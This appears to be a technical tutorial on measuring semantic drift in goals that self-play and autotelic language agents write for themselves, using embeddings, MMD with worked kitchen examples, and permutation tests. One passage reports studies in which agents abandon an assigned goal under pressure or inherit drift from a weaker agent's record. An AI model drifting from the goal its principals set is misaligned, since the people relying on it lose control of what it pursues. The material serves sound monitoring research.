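# Measuring semantic drift in the goals an agent generates for itself: embeddings, distribution distances, coverage and judges

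## Self-generated goals and what it means for them to drift

An autotelic agent is a learning system that sets its own goals and trains on them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a reward, engineers write the tasks. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) describes autotelic agents as learning to represent, generate, select and solve their own problems. An autotelic agent that works in language writes each goal as a sentence, such as "slice a yellow potato", attempts it, and learns from the result.

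Since nobody fixes the goals beforehand, their mix can change during training. An agent that at first sets itself mostly cutting tasks may set itself mostly tidying tasks some thousands of attempts later. Semantic drift is this kind of change in what the goals require, as opposed to how the agent words them. The goals are also the training data, so drift eventually shapes what the agent can do.

### LMA3, an early example

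*Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LMA3, an agent that acts in a text-based simulated kitchen called CookingWorld. The kitchen contains furniture, a few tools and seven ingredients, including potatoes, apples and parsley. An episode lasts 25 steps, and at each step the agent picks one of about 30 to 50 available commands. The kitchen has no built-in tasks or score, so a language model, the ChatGPT of early 2023, supplies both by answering three different prompts.

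The first prompt makes the model a goal generator. It contains the agent's last trajectory (its commands and the game's replies) and up to 60 goals the agent has already mastered. The model proposes a new, more ambitious goal and splits it into two to four subgoals chosen from those mastered goals. For example, the subgoals for serving a meal of roasted sliced potato and fried diced apple were to dice and fry the apple, slice the potato, and cook the potato in the oven. The agent then replays the command sequences it has stored for each subgoal, one after another, with some random exploration at the end.

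After the episode, the second prompt makes the model a relabeler. It reads the new trajectory and lists up to ten things the agent achieved, regardless of what the agent was trying to do. If the agent failed to make a meal but opened three containers along the way, "open three containers" can be added to the known goals. The third prompt serves as the reward function. It takes a trajectory and a list of goals and returns whether, and at which step, the agent reached each one. It also checks the relabeler's list, because a language model can describe events that didn't happen. Colas and colleagues compared the reward function's outputs with human labels on 100 trajectories and found that it missed 9% of real successes and accepted 9% of real failures.

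The agent acts at random in its first episode. For the next 4,000, it samples uniformly from goals that the relabeler has found and the reward function has confirmed, and only then does the goal generator start. Over 10,000 episodes, LMA3 collected around 9,000 distinct goal descriptions, too many to check for change by reading them all.

### The same loop in current models

LMA3's language model kept the same weights throughout, and only the agent's store of command sequences grew. Current systems train the model that writes the goals. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes the usual scheme, in which a proposer creates problems, a solver attempts them, and a verifier checks the answers. The proposer, which other papers call a challenger or a questioner, is the goal generator, and it often starts as a copy of the same model as the solver. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*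 (2026), formally describes the tasks as coming from a distribution that depends on the proposer's parameters, whereas ordinary training draws them from a fixed, human-made one. Any update to the proposer's parameters can therefore alter the tasks.

*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) is the current system most similar to LMA3, since its tasks also involve acting in a simulated world. Its environments are a text-based household, a text-based science laboratory, and simulated phone and web applications. It trains two models in turns, a proposer and a solver, freezing one while the other learns. The proposer explores, declares a task in plain language and carries it out. It then submits a final description, and the system records what has changed in the world. The solver starts from the same initial state, sees only the description, and succeeds if it brings about the same changes.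 In the phone and web applications, a solver trained this way completed 59.67% of the benchmark's tasks, against 62.65% for one trained on human-written tasks.

The proposer's goals tend to move because of how it is rewarded. The main term of its reward is 1 − |2p − 1|, where p is the fraction of attempts in which the solver succeeds. A task that the solver completes in four attempts out of eight earns the full reward of 1. If the solver improves and completes the same task seven times out of eight, the reward falls to 0.25, and it reaches zero when the solver never fails. The proposer therefore gains by moving on from tasks the solver has learned. Liu and colleagues add smaller bonuses for dividing a task into subtasks and for using varied actions. These bonuses also change the goals, and the average number of declared subtasks rose from about 0.8 to 2.3 over training.

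### The description and the success test

In their survey, Colas and colleagues define a goal as a compact goal representation paired with a function that measures progress towards the goal. In a language-based agent, the representation is a sentence called the goal description, and the function is the success test.

Tests of whether an agent has reached its goal vary widely. LMA3 uses a language model to judge success. Explorer-Zero compares states of the world, and in its household and science settings it compares only the types of object, so moving one apple counts the same as moving another. *A Song of Ice and Fire* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler test in ScienceWorld, a text-based science simulation. A goal such as "a substance called sodium chloride" counts as reached if those exact words appear in the game's description of the room.

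A goal's description and its test can change independently. Suppose an agent writes "tidy the kitchen" throughout training. Early on, the snapshot that serves as the test shows the knife in its drawer; later it also shows a bare counter. The agent is now practising something else, but comparing the sentences will not detect the change. If the sentence changes and the test stays the same, the agent has only reworded its goal. Most methods for measuring drift use only descriptions, because these are easy to collect and compare, so they miss changes that occur only in the test.

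### Proposed, selected, attempted, achieved

It also matters where in the loop one collects the descriptions. A generator proposes goals, a filter selects some for training, the agent attempts each selected goal some number of times, and it achieves some outcomes, intended or not. The proposed goals, selected goals, attempts and outcomes can each drift while the populations at adjacent stages stay the same.

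The gap between proposed and selected goals can be large. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied R-Zero, a 2025 self-play system that writes and solves its own mathematics problems. They sampled 200 questions from each of five training rounds and had a stronger model judge whether each was well posed. The valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. To select questions of suitable difficulty, R-Zero keeps only those on which the solver's answers show a moderate level of agreement. Only 27.64% of the questions that passed this filter in round five were valid, so sampling only the proposals would have underestimated the share of invalid questions in the training data. A question with a missing condition presumably makes the solver's answers disagree much as a hard question does, and so passes the filter.

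A filter like this can also cause drift on its own. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) ranks questions by the solver's success rate and trains on the middle of the range. As the solver improves, different questions fall into the middle, even if the proposer's output doesn't change.

A separate rule determines which goals an agent attempts. The ScienceWorld agent picks its next goal from a list of those it has discovered, and Teodorescu and colleagues found that it learned more when it favoured sequences of goals it could achieve some of the time but not reliably. Under that rule, the goals it attempts change as its skill grows, though the list stays the same.

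Achieved goals may look different again. LMA3's thousands of descriptions came from its relabeler, which describes what the agent achieved. Its goal generator produced much less variety. Colas and colleagues found that its complex goals were all recipes of some kind, with different ingredients or styles, and attributed this to the narrowness of the kitchen environment. The same run can therefore look varied or repetitive depending on which stage is sampled. Drift figures need to be reported with the stage they were measured at, and comparisons across checkpoints need to use the same stage.

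### The goal distribution and its context

A goal generator run twice on the same prompt will usually write two different goals, because a language model samples its words at random according to probabilities. Training changes these probabilities. The goal distribution pₜ(g | c) gives the probability that the generator at checkpoint t writes the goal g, given context c. A checkpoint is a saved state of the agent at one point in training, and the context is everything in the generator's prompt. Yu, Liang and colleagues write their challenger in the same form, conditioned on a history that may include earlier questions, answers and documents.

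Context alone can greatly change what a model generates. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, had models generate 1,000 queries under each of several prompting conditions and placed them all in one semantic space. When the prompt included seed material from a pool of 175 example instructions, the queries moved towards that pool. This shift was measured between prompts, not between stages of training. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, saw a similar effect of context in an agent that sets its own tasks and keeps notes in a file between runs. If it did not note that it had done a task, it set itself the same task again. A user's request for something more novel changed the next run's tasks and then lost its effect, because the agent had not written the request down. The observations in this second study are qualitative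 and concern one small model, whose weights did not change.

LMA3's goal generator also used the same language model at episode 5,000 and at episode 10,000, so pₜ(g | c) could not change. The last trajectory and the list of mastered goals in c did change, so the generated goals could change too.

Suppose a generator writes cooking goals 80% of the time after an episode that ends with chopped vegetables on the counter, and 20% of the time after one that ends with a mess. Early in training, the two endings are equally common, so half of all goals are about cooking. Later, the agent has become good at chopping, and 90% of episodes end with chopped vegetables. The share of cooking goals is now 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, an increase of 24 percentage points, even though the generator has not changed.

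Fixed-context sampling removes this effect. The experimenter saves a set of contexts, gives it to every checkpoint, and draws the same number of goals from each context. Any differences between checkpoints then come from the generator or from chance. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) takes the same precaution when measuring language drift, the slide of a model's written reasoning into odd or illegible usage. It defines this drift as the expected divergence between human language and the model's output over prompts from a fixed distribution, because a model has no control over the prompts it receives. An agent whose own behaviour fills its next prompt does have some control, so fixing the prompts is even more important when testing such an agent.

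A set of contexts saved at the start of training lists only beginners' skills, and a late checkpoint may respond to it in ways that never occur in practice, so contexts saved at several points in the run are safer. Fixed contexts only show whether the generator changed. For LMA3 they would show no drift beyond chance, which is correct for the generator, but finding out what the agent was practising late in the run requires the goals from the live log. Comparing the two measurements shows roughly how much of a change came from the generator and how much from its circumstances.

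### What counts as semantic drift

Semantic drift is a change between checkpoints in what the goals drawn from the goal distribution require. Several other changes often occur with it, and some have similar names.

Rewording is the change most similar to semantic drift, but it leaves the task the same. For example, "chop the apple" may become "cut the apple into pieces". *SAHOO* (2026), a scheme for monitoring models that improve themselves, uses word frequencies to measure lexical drift separately from changes in meaning. The two are hard to separate in practice because every measure of meaning starts from words.

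A generator loses diversity when its goal distribution narrows. In R-Zero, Li and colleagues found that the five most common question types rose from 17% of the sample in round one to 69% in round five. Narrowing on that scale involves drift, but a generator can also drift without losing diversity if it replaces one subject with another.

Difficulty depends on the solver as well as the goal. To separate the two, *π-Play* (2026) samples 2,000 questions from each of three checkpoints and gives them all to one fixed solver, whose score fell from 57.1 on the earliest set to 45.1 on the latest. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) likewise reports that a proposer wrote harder questions as training went on. Harder goals are not necessarily a new kind of goal. In their experiments with R-Zero, Yu, Liang and colleagues attribute the rising difficulty mainly to longer questions,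 not deeper reasoning. Cutting an apple into eight equal pieces requires more than just cutting an apple, but whether that difference counts as drift depends on how finely one sorts the goals. Reports of drift should therefore state how finely the goals were sorted.

"Goal drift" usually refers to an agent abandoning a goal that someone gave it. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) told agents in a stock-trading simulation to pursue one aim, such as low emissions, and then exposed them to messages favouring another, such as profit. Their main score measures how much an agent's behaviour changes under this pressure. An agent that puts 80% of its budget into suitable stocks when left alone and 60% under pressure has a drift of 0.2. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that recent agents mostly resist such pressure but often drift when their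 context includes the record of a weaker agent that did. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the term to a temporary subgoal that comes to dominate the overall task. In all three papers, drift can be measured against an assigned goal. When an agent writes its own goals, drift can only be measured against its earlier ones, and moving away from those is not in itself a failure.

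Self-generated goals are meant to change to some extent. Colas and colleagues argue in the LMA3 paper that learning can be open-ended only if the agent frequently updates its goals to match its current abilities. An agent that always kept its first goal distribution would spend its training on tasks it had already mastered. Holding the distribution to a preferred shape can also hurt performance. Li and colleagues tried two strengths of a penalty on repeated question types. The stronger one left the questions more varied, but the solver did worse at mathematics throughout, perhaps because the penalty also removed harder versions of familiar problems. Performance can also fall when change is unchecked. R-Zero's average score on Li and colleagues' mathematics benchmarks peaked at 49.10 in the third round and fell to 34.60 by the tenth, below the 46.17 of the model before any self-play. "Drift"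 is therefore a neutral term here, and measuring the size of the change does not settle how much of it to accept.

### From sentences to vectors

Comparing thousands of goals by meaning requires representing their meaning as numbers. An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, a list of usually several hundred numbers. It is trained to give similar vectors to texts that people would regard as similar. Each goal is then a point in a space where "slice the potato" lies near "cut up the potato" and some way from "open the fridge". The LMA3 paper uses one such model, SentenceBERT, to measure a goal's novelty as its distance from the nearest other goal. These distances reflect the similarities the network learned, which can differ from those that matter to the task.

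The commonest way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. For vectors a and b,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖a‖ is the length of a. Take a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3). The products sum to 12 + 12 = 24, both vectors have length 5, and the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. For a and (−4, 3) the products cancel and the similarity is 0, which means a right angle. The possible values run from 1, for the same direction, to −1, for opposite directions. *SAHOO* converts the figure into a drift score, (1 − cos)/2, so that identical directions give 0 and right angles give 0.5. The first pair above would score 0.02.

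That score compares one earlier response with one later response, but goals rarely pair up this way. The seventeenth goal sampled at one checkpoint has no special connection with the seventeenth at the next, so the measurement has to compare the whole set of points from one checkpoint with the whole set from the other. It has five steps.

The first step is to sample goals from each checkpoint at one named stage of the loop, using the same contexts, prompt wording and sampling settings every time. The sample from the checkpoint chosen as the starting point is the reference set.

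The next step is to embed every goal with the same version of the same embedding model. Vectors from different models occupy different spaces, so distances between them are meaningless.

The next step is to compare each later sample with the reference set, using a distance between distributions. The choice of reference affects the result. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes self-play systems that cycle between types of question from one iteration to the next. Comparing checkpoints only with the first could miss such a cycle whenever it returned to its starting point, while comparing each checkpoint with the previous one would show constant change.

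The fourth step is to calibrate, because a raw distance has no natural scale. Two samples from the same checkpoint differ by chance. If half of a generator's goals are about cutting, two samples of 200 goals will typically differ by about five percentage points in their share of cutting goals. Changes in wording can also produce distance, and the distance between the reference set and a reworded copy of it, called the paraphrase baseline, shows how much. Drift worth reporting should exceed both the chance difference and the paraphrase baseline.

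Finally, someone has to read the goals that moved furthest and the types of goals that grew or shrank, because a distance measures how much the goals changed but doesn't show what changed in them.

Several of the studies above carry out parts of this procedure. No published study appears to have used the two distances best suited to the third step, maximum mean discrepancy and Wasserstein distance, to track an agent's self-set goals through a full training run. Most evidence about how the measures behave comes from models that write their own mathematics and coding problems, and from monitoring other kinds of text.

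### A worked example with three kinds of goal

A small invented example lets us compare the measures by hand. A kitchen agent writes only three kinds of goal, and the embedding model places all goals of the same kind at a single point in a plane. Real embeddings have far more dimensions, and goals of the same kind form a loose cluster. The table gives each kind's position, its share of the goals at the starting checkpoint, and its share after each of two alternative changes, shift X and shift Y.

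| Kind of goal | Position | Start | Shift X | Shift Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cooking | (1, 0) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Tidying | (0, 3) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The example uses straight-line distance because cosine similarity is undefined for a vector of length zero. Cutting is 1 unit from cooking and 3 units from tidying, and cooking is about 3.16 units from tidying. The choice of measure matters less with real embeddings, because many systems scale every vector to length 1. The squared straight-line distance is then exactly 2 − 2 cos(a, b), so both measures rank pairs of goals in the same order.

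Both shifts move 0.3 of the probability away from cutting, which is about 60 goals in a sample of 200. Shift X moves them to cooking, which is close to cutting, and shift Y moves them to tidying, which is three times as far away. Shift Y also has the same three shares as the start in a different order, so an index of variety computed only from the shares would not change. The two shifts are equally large under a measure that ignores positions. A measure that uses positions can distinguish them, but how much larger it makes shift Y depends on how it converts distance into a score.

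## Maximum mean discrepancy between two sets of goals

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) converts distance into a score with a kernel, a function that takes two points and returns a number for how similar they are. The usual choice for embedded text is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²)),

where ‖x − y‖ is the straight-line distance between the points. Two goals at the same point have a similarity of 1, and the similarity falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ controls how fast it falls. In the kitchen example with σ = 1, a cutting goal and a cooking goal have a similarity of 0.61. A cutting goal and a tidying goal, three times as far apart, have a similarity of only 0.01.

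### Mean embeddings

The average of k(x, t) over all the goals x that a checkpoint writes measures how densely those goals are packed around a point t in the space. The function that gives this average for every t is called the mean embedding of the goal distribution. Despite its name, it is not the average of the embedding model's vectors. In the example, shift X lowers the mean embedding from 0.68 to 0.57 at the cutting point and raises it from 0.60 to 0.72 at the cooking point.

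MMD is the distance between two mean embeddings. Its name comes from an equivalent definition, which *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) starts from. Consider every rule that assigns a score to each possible goal, varies smoothly across the space and stays within a fixed overall size. MMD is the largest difference in average score between two checkpoints that any such rule can produce.

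The witness function is the function that attains the maximum mean discrepancy, and it is proportional to the difference between the two mean embeddings. For shift X, that difference is +0.12 at cooking, −0.12 at cutting and almost zero at tidying. Sorting real goals by their witness values puts the kinds that became more common at one end and the kinds that became less common at the other, which is a good order for reading them.

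### The estimate and its three sums

Squared MMD can be written using only similarities between pairs of goals, so nobody has to compute the mean embeddings themselves. With m goals x₁, …, xₘ in the reference set and n goals y₁, …, yₙ from a later checkpoint, Gretton and colleagues estimate it as

MMD²ᵤ = 1/(m(m−1)) Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(n(n−1)) Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2/(mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The sum over pairs of x's gives the average similarity between two different goals in the reference set. The sum over pairs of y's gives the same average for the later sample, and the double sum gives the average similarity between a reference goal and a later one. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) abbreviates the expression to α + β − 2γ. If the generator has not changed, a reference goal and a later goal are on average as alike as two goals from the same checkpoint,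 and the terms cancel. If it has changed, 2γ is less than α + β.

For shift X with σ = 1, α is 0.565, β is 0.588 and γ is 0.541, so squared MMD is 0.565 + 0.588 − 1.082 = 0.071. For shift Y, α is the same, β is 0.457 and γ is 0.422, which gives 0.178. Because each shift only moves 0.3 of the probability from one kind of goal to another, squared MMD can also be calculated as 2 × 0.3² × (1 − k), where k is the similarity between the two kinds. This is 0.18 × 0.39 for shift X and 0.18 × 0.99 for shift Y. Squared MMD is therefore 2.5 times as large for shift Y, the move to tidying, as for shift X, and MMD itself is 1.6 times as large.

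The within-sample sums leave out pairs in which i = j because a goal is always perfectly similar to itself. Including those pairs would add about 0.004 to the estimate for two samples of 200 goals from the starting checkpoint. Without them the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it averages to the true value over many repeated samples. It can therefore be slightly negative when two checkpoints are the same. In that case, with samples of this size, it would exceed 0.01 by chance less than one time in twenty, so 0.071 and 0.178 are both well above what chance would usually produce.

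The formula allows m and n to differ, which is useful because filters often leave different numbers of goals at different checkpoints. But many tests built on it assume equal sample sizes, especially those that also choose the kernel. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) points out that people then discard data, which makes real differences harder to detect, and it extends the theory so that they can use all their data.

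### Changes that some kernels miss

A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different mean embeddings. MMD is then zero only when the two distributions are identical. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, but the linear kernel, the dot product x · y, is not. As *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) explains, its mean embedding retains only the distribution's mean. MMD then reduces to the distance between the two samples' centroids, the average positions of their goals. Shift X moves the centroid from (0.3, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.6), a distance of 0.3, and shift Y moves it to (0.3, 1.5), a distance of 0.9.

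Comparing centroids does not detect changes that leave the average in place. Suppose the kitchen agent also writes washing-up goals, which lie at (0, 1.5), halfway between cutting and tidying. If it switches from only washing-up goals to half cutting and half tidying goals, every goal has changed but the centroid is still (0, 1.5). The linear kernel gives an MMD of zero, while the Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 gives a squared MMD of 0.86. This matters in practice because a monitor that averages cosine similarities, or compares average vectors, is using the linear kernel, since the dot product of vectors scaled to length 1 is their cosine similarity.

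A degree-two polynomial kernel responds to changes in spread as well as in the mean. Gretton and colleagues note that it still cannot separate two distributions with the same mean and variance but different tails.

The guarantee for characteristic kernels also has limits. It applies to vectors, so if the embedding model maps two different goals to the same point, no kernel can distinguish them. It also applies to whole distributions, and samples from different distributions can look alike. Gretton and colleagues give a construction that works against any test. To apply it to goals, suppose one generator always writes a new goal, while another picks each goal at random from a fixed list of 40,000 that were drawn from the first. About three out of five samples of 200 from the second generator will contain no repeats, and such a sample looks exactly like one from the first.

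### Choosing the bandwidth

The bandwidth affects the comparison of shifts X and Y at least as much as the choice between a Gaussian and a linear kernel. The table gives squared MMD for both shifts under several kernels.

| Kernel | Shift X | Shift Y | Y divided by X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 0.2 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 1.0 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 0.071 | 0.178 | 2.5 |
| Gaussian, σ = 5 | 0.0036 | 0.0297 | 8.3 |
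| Average of the three Gaussians | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.5 |
| Linear | 0.09 | 0.81 | 9.0 |

At σ = 0.2, cutting has a similarity of nearly zero with both cooking and tidying, so the kernel treats every pair of different kinds as equally unrelated. MMD is then the same for a near shift as for a far one. Its value is the sum of the squared changes in the shares, 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, which is the formula Gretton and colleagues derive for categories with no positions. At σ = 5, the kernel is wide enough that MMD behaves almost like the distance between centroids, and it would largely miss the washing-up change. Values in different rows are not comparable, because both the values and their chance fluctuations shrink as the bandwidth grows. A small value under a wide kernel may still be clear evidence of change.

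Most users set σ by the median heuristic, which takes the median distance between all pairs of points in the two pooled samples. Gretton and colleagues describe this as a compromise, since the estimate loses all information as σ approaches zero or infinity. In the kitchen example, the heuristic gives σ = 1 for both shifts. Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017), in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, call it safe in many circumstances but say little theory explains why.

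Some of the existing theory needs care when applied to text. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014) finds that the bandwidth stops mattering once it is at least of the order of √d, where d is the number of dimensions, and that smaller bandwidths typically detect less. This result applies to changes in the mean, which even a linear kernel detects. It also assumes that points spread further apart as dimensions are added, whereas vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 units apart. For an embedding model that produces length-1 vectors in 384 dimensions, √d is about 20, and at σ = 20 no two goals would have a kernel similarity below 0.995. The median heuristic avoids this problem because it sets the bandwidth from the actual distances. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) finds that this heuristic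 gives a bandwidth on the edge of the range covered by the paper's theory, and describes it as a reasonable default for that reason.

The heuristic has three practical problems when applied to a training run. The bandwidth depends on the samples, so recomputing it for each checkpoint changes the scale of measurement along with the goals. It is better to choose σ once, for example from the reference set, and keep it for the whole run. The heuristic also fails if a generator collapses. Once more than about 71% of the pooled goals are the same sentence, over half of all pairs are at distance zero, so the median is zero too. Papers also write the Gaussian kernel in different ways, so a reported bandwidth needs to be accompanied by the kernel's formula. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* multiplies the squared distance by σ, which makes the kernel narrower as σ increases. With that formula,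 σ = 1 would give shift X a squared MMD of 0.114 instead of 0.071.

Another option is to average Gaussian kernels with several bandwidths, as in the table's fourth row. The result is still a kernel, because a sum of kernels is a kernel, and it is sensitive to both fine and coarse changes. It doesn't weight them equally, though. Here the narrowest kernel contributes most of the total for shift X and nearly half for shift Y. A single moderate bandwidth works better if the main aim is to distinguish near shifts from far ones.

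### The permutation test

The permutation test finds out what values of squared MMD chance alone produces, using only the goals already collected. With 200 goals from each of two checkpoints, it goes as follows:

1. Compute the kernel for every pair among the 400 goals, and calculate the observed squared MMD.
2. Remove the labels that show which checkpoint wrote each goal.
3. Shuffle the goals, label 200 of them "earlier" and the other 200 "later", and recalculate squared MMD.
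4. Repeat the shuffle many times, typically 1,000.
5. Take the share of shuffled values that are at least as large as the observed one. This is the p-value.

If the generator has not changed, the labels are arbitrary, and the observed value should be typical of the shuffled values. If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles reach it, the p-value is 0.003, and chance is a poor explanation. The calculation is fast because shuffling changes only the grouping, not the similarities. Setting the bandwidth with the median heuristic does not invalidate the test, since shuffling labels does not change the pooled median.

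Instead of using permutation, someone who still has the earlier checkpoint can sample from it repeatedly and calculate MMD between pairs of those samples. This requires many more goals, but *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) notes that permutation may be slightly worse at detecting real differences.

A low p-value is evidence that some change occurred, and the MMD estimate measures its size. With enough goals, even a trivial change gives a low p-value. A long run also involves many tests, which affects the choice of alarm threshold.

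### Goals that come in groups

Both the theory and the simple shuffle assume that each goal is drawn independently, but logged goals rarely are. If LMA3 spends an episode cooking, most of the descriptions its relabeler writes for that episode will be about cooking. Goals that a generator writes from the same prompt also share that prompt's context.

Suppose a log holds 200 goals from each checkpoint, ten from each of 20 episodes. Half of all episodes are about cooking, and all ten goals from a cooking episode are cooking goals. The generator and the agent have not changed. If the goals were independent, the two samples would typically differ by about 5 percentage points in their share of cooking goals. Because each episode contributes ten goals on the same topic, the typical difference is about 16 points. The simple shuffle scatters each episode's goals over both groups, so its shuffled samples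 again differ by only about 5 points. The real difference then looks exceptional, and the test raises a false alarm more than 40% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

The remedy is to shuffle whole episodes. All ten goals from an episode keep the same label, and the test assigns 20 of the 40 episodes to each sample. The shuffled samples then vary as much as real samples do. The estimate also needs correcting, because goals from the same episode are more alike than goals from different episodes, which inflates the within-sample averages. One can leave same-episode pairs out of those sums, just as the formula leaves out i = j. If neighbouring episodes are also related, for example because the list of mastered goals changes slowly, the test should shuffle blocks of consecutive episodes instead.

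When goals are sampled from fixed contexts, the shuffle should instead be done separately within each saved context. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this in a test that compares language models by the tools they choose in a set of standard situations. The procedure is valid if a model's answers to the same prompt are independent. If a goal generator lists five goals in one reply, those goals are not independent, so whole replies should be shuffled rather than individual goals.

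When the contexts are fixed, it also helps to compare goals only within the same context. Gao and colleagues do this by setting the kernel to zero for any two texts with different prompts. For example, a generator might write cooking goals after calm episodes and tidying goals after messy ones, then later do the reverse. If the two contexts are equally common, the pooled goals are unchanged, so ordinary MMD misses the reversal, but a comparison within contexts detects it.

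A claim about a training method, rather than one trained agent, needs several runs, and the test treats each run as a single unit. If the method causes no drift, the early and late samples within each run are interchangeable, so the test either swaps them or leaves them in place for each run. Six runs allow 64 arrangements. Swapping all six gives the same MMD as swapping none, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or about 0.03. With five runs it is about 0.06, so the test can't reach the usual 0.05 level, however large the drift or however many goals each run contains.

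### Early use in monitoring text

Engineers have used MMD to monitor changes in the text that reaches a deployed model. In *Uncovering Drift in Textual Data*, Khaki, Aditya and colleagues (2023) studied an Amazon classifier that decides whether a sentence is about shopping. They embedded the text with BERT, a language model, and used MMD to compare the classifier's development data with later data, month by month, over about three years. The correlation between MMD and the classifier's error, measured as its loss, was 0.77. Both rose over the period, so some of that correlation may just reflect the passage of time. Still, the result suggests that MMD on embeddings can track gradual changes in text that affect a model's performance.

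Khaki and colleagues average the embeddings within small batches and then apply MMD to the averages, which would be risky for goals. In one of their experiments, a batch held 64 texts. Batches of 64 goals from the washing-up example, half cutting and half tidying, would nearly all have averages within 0.4 units of (0, 1.5), where the washing-up goals started. Averaging before applying the kernel would therefore miss most of the changes that the linear kernel misses.

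Sodar and Sekseria (2023), in *Detecting Covariate Drift in Text Data Using Document Embeddings and Dimensionality Reduction*, tested MMD on news articles with a known amount of change. Their reference set had 15,000 articles, none about sport, and their test sets of 5,000 articles ranged from 0% to 100% sport. With one type of neural embedding, MMD detected a change at 10% sport and, on average, found no significant change at 0%. With vectors built from weighted word counts, MMD found a highly significant change even at 0%. A likely cause is that they fitted the word-count representation to the reference articles, so it would represent them differently from unseen ones. For goals, it is safer to use an embedding model trained on neither sample.

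### Model Equality Testing

The most thorough tests of MMD on text generated by language models come from work on detecting altered models. Companies that sell access to an open model sometimes serve an altered version, for instance one that stores its weights at lower numerical precision to save money. Gao and colleagues developed Model Equality Testing to detect this from the text alone. A user sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then runs an MMD test on the two sets of completions. Applying the same procedure to two checkpoints of a goal generator gives the fixed-context comparison described above.

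Their main experiments used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a short Wikipedia extract. Completions were up to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. They compared three kernels that work directly on text, without an embedding model. The one-hot kernel gives 1 if two completions are identical and 0 otherwise. The all-substrings kernel counts the sequences that two completions have in common. The Hamming kernel counts the positions where two completions have the same token.

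The Hamming kernel did best with small samples. With an average of ten completions per prompt, or 250 from each model, its median power (the share of real differences that a test detects) was 77.4% across lower-precision and watermarked versions of five models. The one-hot kernel is characteristic, meaning that with unlimited data it can detect any difference between two distributions, while the Hamming kernel can detect only differences in how often each token occurs at each position. But the one-hot kernel counts exact matches, and in a small sample hardly any two completions are identical, so it fails for much the same reason as a Gaussian kernel with a tiny bandwidth. Whether a kernel is characteristic is therefore a poor basis for choosing one when there are only a few hundred goals.

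Gao and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters further on 1,000 examples and used an MMD test with a Hamming kernel to compare successive checkpoints with the original. After one pass through the data, only 42 training steps, the test had more than 50% power, even when the new examples were computer code and the test prompts were from Wikipedia. An MMD test can therefore detect small amounts of training, including effects on subjects that the training did not cover. This sensitivity only partly helps in measuring semantic drift, because the Hamming kernel compares tokens. A generator that began to write "cut up the apple" instead of "chop the apple" would also trigger the test, though the goal is the same.

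Gao and colleagues also applied the test to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and it flagged 11 as different from the originals. They then measured the size of the differences using 100 completions per prompt, a larger sample than before, because estimating a distance well requires more data than detecting one. One service was as far from the model it claimed to offer as that model was from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. On a set of coding problems, however, differences in MMD accounted for only about 39% of the variation in differences in accuracy. Some pairs of services were far apart in MMD because they gave different kinds of wrong answers.

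### Low power and false alarms

Later work found that the test performs much worse in some conditions. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, used it to try to detect Llama models whose weights were stored as 8-bit integers. For smaller models, its power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, its false-alarm rate. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' detailed results, in which power against 8-bit versions was 100% for two 70-billion-parameter models but only 8% for one of the 8-billion-parameter models. Power depends on how much a change alters the output, and lower precision barely alters the output of some models.

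Cai and colleagues then mixed altered and original completions from the larger models. When 20% of the completions came from the altered version, power fell to about 5%. This happens because, if a fraction ε of a sample comes from a different distribution, the mean embedding moves only ε of the way towards it. Squared MMD is then ε² times its full value, or 4% of it when ε is 20%. In the kitchen example, a fifth of shift X would move 12 goals in a sample of 200, and squared MMD would fall from 0.071 to 0.003, well within the range expected by chance. MMD is therefore poorly suited to detecting a new kind of goal while it is still rare.

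The same audit found large distances between instances of the same model, even from a reputable provider. Cai and colleagues attribute them to differences in the software that runs the models. A team that changes its software or hardware during a training run could mistake the resulting distances for drift. It can guard against this by regenerating all the goals from saved checkpoints on a single system.

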